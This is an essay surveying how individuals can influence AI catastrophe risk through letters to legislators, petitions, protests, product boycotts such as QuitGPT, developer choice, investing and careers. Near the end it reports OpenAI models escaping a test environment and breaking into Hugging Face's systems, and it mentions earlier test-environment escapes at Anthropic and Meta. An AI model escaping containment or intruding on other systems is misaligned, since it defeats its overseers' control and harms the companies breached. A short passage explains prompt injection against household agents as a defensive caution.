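One more email adds little to the total a congressional office receives. *Writing Your Representatives*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research that a typical member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and guesses that the number is now about 3,000. A sudden surge in contacts is harder to ignore. In Hot Air's *Here's why you should call, not email, your legislators* (2016), a former congressional staffer called Ellsworth says that heavy calling could bring an office to a halt. She would then alert senior staff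 in Washington, and the legislator sometimes put out a statement.

The essay also describes a survey in which senior congressional staff gave the most weight to in-person visits, then to individual messages from constituents, then to lobbyists, and the least to form letters. Staff have an obvious reason to claim that they listen to constituents, but congressional offices favoured donors in an experiment described in *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a research review published by an advocacy group. A campaign asked 191 offices for meetings and, at random, described the attendees as either local constituents or local donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors.

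Legislators may also dismiss people who disagree with them. In Hoptown Chronicle's *Contacting your legislator?*, the communication researcher Daniel Bergan describes an experiment in which local officials read an invented email about the minimum wage. The officials thought writers who disagreed with them understood the issue less well and were less sincere. Writers who cited a study seemed better informed.

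A message is therefore most likely to change a legislator's vote when the legislator is undecided, few other people have written, and the vote is expected to be close but is still weeks away.

### Two randomised experiments

Comparing legislators who received messages with those who did not is misleading, because campaigns usually concentrate on the legislators they think they can persuade. Bergan has run two randomised experiments, which avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive messages.

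In an experiment published in 2009, a researcher worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into a group that received emails from the coalition's supporters and a group that did not. The emails, only about three per legislator, raised support on two key votes by an estimated 20 percentage points but had no effect on procedural votes.

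Bergan and Richard Cole ran the other experiment in Michigan in 2011 and published it as *Call Your Legislator* (2014). It concerned a bill requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. The researchers randomly assigned all 148 state legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

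More calls did not help. Bergan suggests on a London School of Economics blog that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough. He and Cole also found no reliable difference between the parties, or between legislators in safe and competitive districts.

These two experiments are the best on the question, but their samples were small, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The same researcher led both, and each covered one campaign in one state.

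### Why a national AI bill is different

A New Hampshire representative has about 3,000 constituents, so three emails came from about one in a thousand of them. The same share of a US House district would be about 760 people.

Messages have also become easier to send, so they are a weaker sign that the sender cares. In 2025, people registered an opinion online more than 170,000 times on bills before the New Hampshire House, an average of 179 per bill, according to Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?*. Citizens Count's staff have heard legislators say their colleagues disregard these entries. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that a higher volume of messages did not change their responses on prominent issues and hurt the cause on obscure ones.

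The anti-bullying bill was not prominent, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on well-publicised issues that divide the parties. Spending by rival AI super PACs in the midterms suggests that AI is becoming one of those issues. In September, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans in Congress were dismissing apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab. A legislator who believes that will probably see many worried emails as part of the same publicity. People who oppose regulation can write too, and if both sides send similar numbers of messages, they may cancel out.

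On some AI questions, legislators still have no firm position, and a citizen can ask for something specific. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, asked its subscribers to object. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Many governors and state attorneys general had also objected, so nobody knows whether the public's messages made a difference.

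### How many messages change an outcome?

*Writing Your Representatives* uses Bergan's experiments to estimate how many messages it takes, on average, to change the outcome of one vote. The median estimate is 17,000 for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress. The model combines how much one message shifts a legislator's vote, how many legislators there are, and how often a shift of one percentage point would have reversed the result. The paper estimates the last of these from congressional voting records.

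In a simplified version of the calculation, if each of Michigan's 148 legislators gets 22 calls (3,256 in total) and average support rises by 12 points, each point takes about 270 calls. For 17,000 messages to change one outcome, a one-point shift would then have to reverse the result of about one vote in 63. The essay cautiously assumes that messages have less effect than in the experiments, so in its model a one-point shift must reverse results more often than that.

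The essay estimates how many messages Congress receives by scaling Michigan's number up by population and then doubling it, because Congress probably gets more messages per person. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so these two steps would give about 1.2 million messages. The published estimate is nearly twice that, so the model must include another adjustment.

The weakest assumption is that each message has the same effect. In Michigan, 65 calls worked no better than 22. If only the first call to each legislator mattered, 148 calls would have been enough to raise support by 12 points, which is about 12 calls per point instead of 270. In that case, early messages to a state legislator who seldom hears from anyone would have much more effect than the average suggests, and another message to a congressional office that gets 3,000 a week would have almost none.

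The author gives a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million messages to change an outcome in Congress, and has only weak to moderate confidence in the conclusion. The median cost is $58 million, or about $26 per message, nearly all of it the value of the time people spend writing. The author is not neutral about AI laws and would probably pay that much to pass a federal version of New York's RAISE Act.

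Taken literally, the estimate implies that one message to Congress is about 27 times as likely to be decisive as an average vote in the 2008 presidential election, which had a 1 in 60 million chance according to Gelman and colleagues. However, the message would change only one vote on one bill, while a president makes decisions for four years. The estimate is also an average over many bills. If a bill is 100 votes short in the House, an individual message has almost no chance of changing the outcome.

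### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, provides a web tool for writing to politicians. By mid-2026 it said it had helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Its report on its work up to January 2026 lists more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain, or about five each (Andrea, 2026).

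If all 195,000 messages had gone to Congress over one year, each of its 535 members would have received about seven a week among roughly 3,000 other contacts. ControlAI produced these totals itself, and it has an interest in making the campaign look large because the same report invites donors to get in touch. Even exact totals would not show whether any legislator changed position.

An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by a user called lgonza, reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by May 5, 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The statement calls superintelligence a threat to national security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and the assessment estimates that these directly brought in about 5 to 10 of the signatures.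 That is 4% to 8% of the total, or roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Direct briefings by ControlAI staff seem to have brought in many more politicians. The group held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and about 48.5% of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Others signed without one.

The emails look better when the methods are compared by time spent. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that signing a form letter takes about two minutes, so 1,000 to 2,000 form letters would take volunteers 33 to 67 hours. About three staff members worked on British politicians for 16 months. At 150 hours a month each, that is 7,200 hours, or about 60 hours for each signature that did not come from emails. The two methods may therefore have taken similar time per signature, though personally written emails would have taken volunteers much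 longer.

The assessment cannot cleanly separate the effect of the emails from that of the briefings. An email from a constituent might have persuaded a politician to accept a meeting, and its effect would then be attributed to the briefing. Politicians who agreed to meet may also have been more sympathetic from the start. Nobody randomly chose who got emails or briefings, whereas Bergan did randomise emails and calls. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, found no effect in four randomised experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. But those lobbyists met legislators only once or twice, and a longer relationship might work better.

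The assessment isn't independent either. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose this conflict of interest. A low estimate for the emails and a high one for the briefings both support their conclusion that ControlAI's outreach to lawmakers deserves more funding.

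Signing in support of a campaign also falls short of voting for legislation. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, and 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when the assessment came out in May.

Letters to legislators contributed to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in support of a climate law, and 412 MPs signed a motion backing the idea. But climate change was already a familiar issue, Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff, and over 100 other groups joined the campaign.

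### Petitions

Signing a petition takes less effort than writing a letter, so an official learns less from it about how much the signer cares. Some petitions have a formal effect. On the British Parliament's website, a petition with 10,000 signatures gets a response from the government, and one with 100,000 is considered for debate, though the US Congress has no such rule. One more signature could be decisive when a British petition is near either threshold.

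The best-known petition about AI catastrophe is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who served in administrations of opposing parties. By early 2026 more than 136,000 people had signed.

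The petition's famous signers made news because they were famous and disagreed about most other things, while an ordinary person's signature only adds one to a large total. About a year later Sanders and Casar proposed a ban, but Sanders had already been warning about AI, so the petition may have had little to do with it. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an earlier letter from the same institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no major developer paused.

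A signature may also encourage other people to sign. Magee describes an experiment with 400 Change.org petitions in which researchers randomly varied whether visitors saw 5, 23, 41 or 59 existing signatures. Showing higher numbers led to more new signatures, but the effect was modest. This gives people a reason to sign a new petition early. Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, a petition started on September 30, 2026, had 135 signatures toward a goal of 250. It asks Congress to support the superintelligence ban and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, address data centres' water use, and investigate the Trump administration's AI dealings with China. Someone who wants only the ban would also be endorsing the other demands.

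### Protests

Marching is stronger evidence that a person cares than sending an email, because it takes hours and may mean losing a day's pay. *Exploiting Information Power* calls this the Pain Principle: an act that requires sacrifice is believable because people who do not care would not bother. It adds that when each act requires little sacrifice, a campaign needs many more of them to be convincing.

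AI protests so far are better evidence of a few people's commitment than of mass support. In May 2024, about 20 people joined a PauseAI protest outside a government department in London. Dozens protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a few hundred marched through the same part of the city in February 2026. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Few forms of protest are harder on the protester, but Anthropic did not stop developing AI, and politicians can learn little from one person's hunger strike about how other voters feel.

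Larger protests can affect politics. On April 15, 2009, hundreds of thousands of Americans attended Tea Party rallies against taxes and government spending. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry, because rain keeps some people at home but should have no other effect on politics. In the dry places, rallies were larger, Republicans later won more votes, and local members of Congress voted more conservatively.

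Politicians also seem to notice whether protesters agree with one another. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed fictional television reports about a protest to Belgian politicians and varied the details. The politicians moved closer to the protesters' position when the crowd was large and united. A march that combines people worried about extinction, jobs, art and electricity bills may draw a larger but less united crowd.

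Some tactics put people off. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s raised the Democratic share of the vote in nearby counties, while violent ones probably pushed white voters toward the Republicans in 1968. In Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's experiments (*The Activist's Dilemma*, 2020), extreme tactics such as blocking a highway reduced support for a movement, even among people who already sympathised with its cause. Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office. This brought the group publicity, but similar tactics could reduce support for it.

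A small protest may feel pointless to someone who would gladly join a big one. Visitors to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for a halt to superintelligence, could pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people did the same. Signing up takes little effort, and nobody has to travel unless enough people pledge.

### What advocacy groups ask people to do

The main groups that warn about AI catastrophe publish lists of actions for their supporters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes *Take Action*, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes *Take Action on AI*.

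| Group | Main request to the public | Policy it wants |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Write to legislators, or join a local chapter | A global ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Email politicians, or join a protest | A pause on the most powerful AI |
| CAIS | Send a personal message to federal and state representatives | Responsible development and regulation |
| MIRI | Talk to other people about the risk | An international "off-switch" for dangerous projects |
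| The book's website | Write to legislators, or promise to march | A halt to superintelligence |

Four of the five ask people to contact politicians. MIRI mainly asks people to talk about the issue with others, because it thinks leaders will act only if much of the public demands action. It prefers conversations that reach many people at once, such as podcasts, and warns against letting the issue become partisan. It also lists jobs and places to donate.

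The agreement is only weak evidence that writing to politicians works, because the groups share many ideas and some people, and a web form is an easy way to give every visitor something to do. They agree less about what the message should request. CAIS wants people to advocate regulation in general, while ControlAI opposes any policy that does not deal with extinction risk and gives a moratorium on data centres as an example. Someone who signs ControlAI's message because a data centre is planned nearby may therefore not be asking for what they want.

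*Writing Your Representatives* compared the forms and found that those from ControlAI and the book's website expressed general concern about extinction but named no bill. A staff member would have had trouble recording such a message as a position on a particular vote. People who use these forms can fix this by adding a bill's name and whether they want the legislator to support or oppose it.

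## Choosing, cancelling and boycotting AI products

Most people who use a chatbot could switch to a similar one in a few minutes, or stop using chatbots altogether. Their choice could affect the risk of AI catastrophe in three ways. A cancelled subscription leaves the developer with less money to build more powerful systems. If many people cancel at once and say why, managers and investors may change how the company behaves to protect its reputation. A customer who moves to a developer they consider more careful helps that developer grow.

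### How much a subscription matters to a developer

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, meaning that its recent sales would add up to that much over 12 months. Here is what OpenAI would lose if customers left and nobody replaced them:

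| Who leaves | Revenue lost per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One $20 subscriber | $240 | 1 part in 208 million |
| A million $20 subscribers | $240 million | 0.48% |
| 21 million $20 subscribers | $5 billion | 10% |
| A million free users | $2–3 million | About 0.005% |

A million cancellations would therefore cost OpenAI less than two days' sales. The percentage depends on how one counts revenue. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that an earlier figure of $70 billion used Anthropic's method, which includes the full price of sales made through cloud companies. The loss would be 0.34% of that figure and 0.69% of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects to earn in all of 2026.

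Free users bring in money mainly through advertising. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), ChatGPT's ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. That makes roughly $2 to $3 a year for each free user, about a hundredth of what a $20-a-month subscriber pays. Free users also cost money to serve, so OpenAI might lose less money if some of them left. But OpenAI can train on their conversations unless they opt out, and a large audience impresses investors.

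OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that half of the company's revenue came from businesses, according to a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. A person who chooses software for an employer with 500 staff may therefore have more influence at work than at home.

Investors also supply a great deal of money. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so customers covered less than half of its costs (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion this year. At that rate the money would last almost three years, and a million cancellations would shorten that by five or six days.

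Losing customers could also make a company compete harder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI slipped behind Anthropic by some measures, then recovered with new models, aggressive price cuts and more work on AI agents. Someone who cancels to slow AI development could end up speeding it up, especially if managers think the customer left for a better product.

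A single cancellation could still be decisive. Suppose managers reconsider a policy each time they lose another 100,000 customers. Each cancellation then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering that review, which is high compared with the chance that most votes have of deciding an election. But under the civic-action formula, the customer also needs reason to think that the new policy would lower the risk of catastrophe.

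### The calls to cancel ChatGPT in 2026

The largest campaign against an AI product so far, QuitGPT, was mostly about issues other than catastrophe risk. It began in January 2026 and spread through Reddit, Instagram and dedicated websites. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes it as a political and ethical protest that urged people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and use other chatbots. The organisers objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump super PAC, and to the US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site, they were inspired by the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who argued that a drop in OpenAI's subscriber numbers could unsettle the stock market and so put pressure on Trump.

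A second, larger wave followed at the end of February. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that OpenAI agreed to deploy its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same deal. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic's Claude became the top app in Apple's US store that weekend.

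A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as on Friday, but without Friday's number nobody can work out how many people left. IBTimes UK compares the rise with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", but that figure is the usual day-to-day change in uninstalls. If 9% of users left every day, ChatGPT would lose almost half of them in a week. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people who deleted it may have kept paying or continued to use the website.

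ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 and 132% higher in April than in the same months of 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). ChatGPT's audience had roughly doubled over that year, which alone would about double uninstalls, so much of April's increase may have had nothing to do with the boycott. If so, its strongest effect lasted only a month or so.

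The campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures by early March, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. If every signer had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, but many of them probably weren't paying. ChatGPT has since gained some 300 million weekly users. Dina reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third. It might have grown faster without the boycott, particularly in the second quarter, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. But business customers must account for most of the roughly $6.8 billion increase in Anthropic's revenue that quarter, because earning that much from people leaving ChatGPT would have required more than 100 million new subscribers at $20 a month.

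The protest may have had more effect on OpenAI's conduct than on its sales. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. Journalists and some OpenAI employees had also criticised the deal, so the cancellations may not have been decisive.

Managers who read the campaign's complaints would have learned that customers disliked Trump and the Pentagon contract, but little about whether they wanted slower development or more safety tests. Extinction and loss of control were not among the main complaints. The protesters' fears about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons did overlap with one route to catastrophe, because these technologies could help a small group seize permanent power.

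### When boycotts change what companies do

Monroe Friedman (1985) examined 90 American boycotts of the 1970s and judged about a quarter at least partly successful. The sociologist Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their reputation was already declining. King thinks boycotts seldom hurt sales much and work mainly by threatening a company's public image.

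A bad image can hurt the people who run a company by lowering its share price. King and Soule (2007) found that protests against US companies from 1962 to 1990 typically lowered the target's share price by 0.4% to 1%. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly yet, but it has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. A similar percentage fall would take $5 billion to $12.5 billion off that valuation, at least 20 times what a million subscribers pay in a year.

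The effect may not be so large. King and Soule found that protests did less harm to companies that the press had already covered heavily, because investors had other information about them. Few companies get more coverage than OpenAI. The evidence on share prices is also mixed. Koku, Akhigbe and Springer (1997) found that prices rose slightly, on average, when a boycott was announced or threatened.

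Boycotts can also prompt their opponents to buy more of the product. In 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods praised Trump, and critics called for a boycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% as Trump's supporters bought its products, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. A boycott of an AI company over its Pentagon work could similarly attract customers who approve of that work. The 2023 boycott of Bud Light, which had worked with a transgender influencer, was more damaging. Drinkers could easily switch to another light beer, which may be why sales stayed more than a quarter below their usual level for months, and people can switch chatbots nearly as easily.

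Some successful boycotts demanded something the company could do cheaply. In the late 1980s, American campaigners asked shoppers not to buy tuna from boats whose nets killed dolphins. In April 1990 the largest canner, StarKist, promised to stop buying such tuna, and its two main competitors followed the same day. The demand was clear to shoppers, and compliance added only a few cents to the price of a can. An AI company could also meet a demand for an outside audit fairly cheaply, but to stop pursuing superintelligence it would have to abandon its main goal.

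The sociologist Dana Fisher, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, says a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, but a big enough one can put pressure on it. Timing may also matter, because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 and its managers probably have more reason than usual to avoid bad publicity before then. Several AI-related shares were falling when Forlini reported on December 4 that OpenAI's revenue had stalled about 20% below its internal expectations. Forlini partly blamed a disappointing model for the shortfall, which equals about 52 million $20 subscriptions, far more than any boycott has achieved.

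People who cancel over catastrophe risk can at least tell the company why. A customer who writes "I will come back when you publish an independent safety audit" gives managers a specific change to consider.

### Choosing a more careful developer

A customer who wants to compare developers can start with their safety frameworks, documents describing which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The customer can check whether a framework includes outside testing and whether the company can drop a promise that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had committed not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, but dropped that commitment in February 2026.

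Reading several frameworks takes hours, so most customers would do better with an independent rating. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade the main developers on matters such as risk assessment, transparency and plans for controlling very advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got about a D. People who disagree with the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence may also disagree with its grading standards.

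Nobody knows whether a better grade means a lower risk of catastrophe. Car safety ratings are easier to check because crashes are common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers of cars with its best rating in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its worst. There have been no AI catastrophes to compare with the grades. Smaller accidents, such as the escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, are a poor substitute because counting them would penalise the companies that disclose them.

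Ratings may be more useful for telling the best companies from the worst than for choosing between the leaders. Security matters, for example, because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, but EconoTimes reports that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale. A customer who cares most about preventing theft therefore has little reason to prefer either.

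Even if a customer could identify the most careful company, buying from it might speed up the AI race. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, and Mills reports that the company has signed computing deals set to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who subscribes to Claude for safety reasons helps pay for those deals, and other companies may then spend more to keep up.

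The usual reply is that people will buy AI from somebody, and the money does less harm if it goes to a careful developer. This argument is stronger for people who switch than for new subscribers. A switcher moves $240 a year between developers and leaves the industry's total revenue about the same, while a new subscriber adds $240 to it. Whether switching lowers the risk then depends on the argument for keeping careful developers in the lead. The amounts are small either way, since a million people moving to Anthropic would add about 0.35% to its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

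People who reject that argument can cancel without signing up elsewhere, but they may give up a lot. If a chatbot is worth $100 a month to someone who pays $20, cancelling leaves them $960 a year worse off. Switching usually means losing much less, so it takes less evidence to justify. A customer who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched can ignore safety grades and choose by price and quality. One who thinks excessive caution delays new medicines might choose a company that develops AI faster.

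### Shares and pensions

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and many people will soon own some through a pension or index fund without having chosen to. Refusing to buy them has little direct effect, because in ordinary trading the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. Divestment could in theory make it more expensive for a company to raise money, but *The Impact of Impact Investing*, by Berk and van Binsbergen, estimates that the effect is too small to change what companies do.

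Shareholders can also vote. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board with the support of large pension funds. Pension savers can ask their fund how it votes on AI safety proposals. Shareholder votes won't help much at a company whose founder controls most of them, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### Settings that protect the user

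Users can do much more about smaller harms. OpenAI's Dots is an agent that follows up on business tasks and monitors household expenses. An agent with access to someone's email and bank card could buy the wrong thing or send a private document to a stranger. It could also follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page, which is called prompt injection.

Before using an agent, people can connect only the accounts it needs, require it to ask before it pays for anything or sends a message, and give it a card with a low limit, such as $100, to cap the cost of a mistaken purchase. These precautions make sense whichever company supplies the agent and however likely the user thinks a catastrophe is, but they don't affect what developers build next.

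## Career choices, volunteering and donations

People who want to do more about AI risk than switch chatbots can work on the problem themselves or donate to fund other people's work. Few adults are well placed to work on it themselves. *What should you do next?*, a 2026 guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, sorts readers into people who work at a leading AI company, people with political or public influence, and people whose professional skills could affect how AI is built or used. Most people in jobs such as bus driving don't belong to any of these groups.

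### Who could change jobs

Students have to choose a field anyway, and people looking for work have to apply somewhere, so considering AI safety takes little extra effort. But someone starting college now might not graduate before very powerful AI arrives, as Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out in an interview it published in 2026. He also thought that a person with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. If the figure is 10, a student choosing between helping now and helping in ten years would help more on average by waiting, provided there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that ten years won't be too late.

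Some professionals already have useful skills. Todd says many of the organisations 80,000 Hours surveyed were short of managers, accountants and recruiters. They also need lawyers, writers and people who understand government. He thinks someone can move into such a role within a few months by taking a short course, asking people in the field what they need, applying widely and completing a small project to show employers. Jess Whittlestone, for example, studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at a British think tank. Stories like hers don't show how many people tried and failed, and Todd admits many of the jobs attract a lot of applicants.

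Most adults, though, can't realistically expect a career in AI safety, because there are so few jobs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. Readers objected that the method misses researchers at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups, and counts too many staff at some institutes with broader interests. But even if the field were ten times as large and everyone in it were American, it would employ only about one in 25,000 American adults.

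Older career advice can give the wrong impression of the job market in AI safety. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream* told readers that far too few people were working on AI risk, though its author guessed that less than half of those readers should do so. The field has grown much larger since, and its training programmes now reject most applicants. 80,000 Hours still thinks some work is neglected, and its *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends helping other people enter the field, because an hour spent on this may lead to many hours of research or policy work.

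### What one more worker adds

A new worker's impact is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would do 10 units of useful work a year and the runner-up for the job would have done 9. Hiring the researcher adds one unit, plus any useful work the runner-up does elsewhere. If nobody else could have filled the post, hiring the researcher adds all 10 units. If the work makes catastrophe more likely, hiring a better worker increases the harm.

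Competition for training places suggests that many applicants are replaceable. MATS (2026), which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, or one per 18 applicants. In its analysis of earlier rounds, information from the applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The last person admitted may therefore be little better than the first person rejected. But the ratings cover only people who got in, so they don't show that a typical rejected applicant would have done as well.

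Applying can still be worthwhile for someone with a small chance. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* includes a calculator for a similar programme:

value of applying = chance of a place × (value of the fellowship − value of the alternative) + value of what the applicant learns − value of the time spent applying

In one of its examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting a fellowship. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in experience, contacts and other benefits, but would replace part-time work paying £3,000. The chance of getting it is therefore worth 2% × £12,500, or £250. After adding £10 for what the applicant learns and subtracting £80 for four hours' work, applying is worth £180. An early-career professional with a 10% chance but a £16,000 income to give up loses £20 by applying, unless they can finish the application faster.

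A commenter objected that the chances are probably very uneven, with a few strong candidates likely to get in and most others having almost no chance. If the undergraduate's real chance is 0.2%, applying loses £45. The commenter added that many applicants would otherwise spend the time applying for jobs they were more likely to get.

### Joining a leading AI company

People worried about catastrophe disagree about whether to work for the companies that could cause it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives the overall recommendation "it's complicated". It describes the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including those in marketing and product design, as mainly speeding up AI development. It makes an exception for some roles in safety research, security and policy, because employees have access to the strongest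 models, more computing power and the managers who set the rules.

One argument for joining is that a careful company can set an example. According to the guide, Anthropic's 2023 safety framework prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But Anthropic dropped one of its main commitments in February 2026, so the example may not last.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises engineers not to join AI companies. It argues that much of the companies' safety research helps them build and sell stronger models. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, partly to make models easier to control, but it also made chatbots much more marketable. The essay argues that new employees are unlikely to steer a company against its financial interests, and notes that many of OpenAI's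 safety-focused staff left. Someone who joins to sound the alarm may be too junior to see the most sensitive information, and will probably get only one chance to use what they learn.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice in November 2025, when he left a foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks that a particular job can reduce risk even at a company that increases it. He worries that his salary and shares could bias him, and that too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic. Before joining, he negotiated permission to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, but most new employees could not get such terms.

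The dispute is about whether a particular job reduces the risk more than it adds to it by speeding up AI, which outsiders can rarely measure. Some people defend taking a harmful job by arguing that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, because a job offer suggests that the employer expects the applicant to do the job better than the next candidate. A person also can't consistently claim to be irreplaceable in safety work but replaceable in every other job.

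An accountant or recruiter might have similar job offers from an AI company and a hospital. Working at the AI company would mostly help it grow. Someone who thinks its growth is dangerous therefore has a reason to prefer the hospital, but someone who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched, or that faster AI will save lives, does not.

### What employees can do that other citizens can't

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees, shows how different their position is from an ordinary citizen's. It had 1,134 signatories when it came out on July 28, 2026, and more than 1,200 a day later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow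 AI development deliberately, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model involved in the break-in, and no voter or customer could have made either decision.

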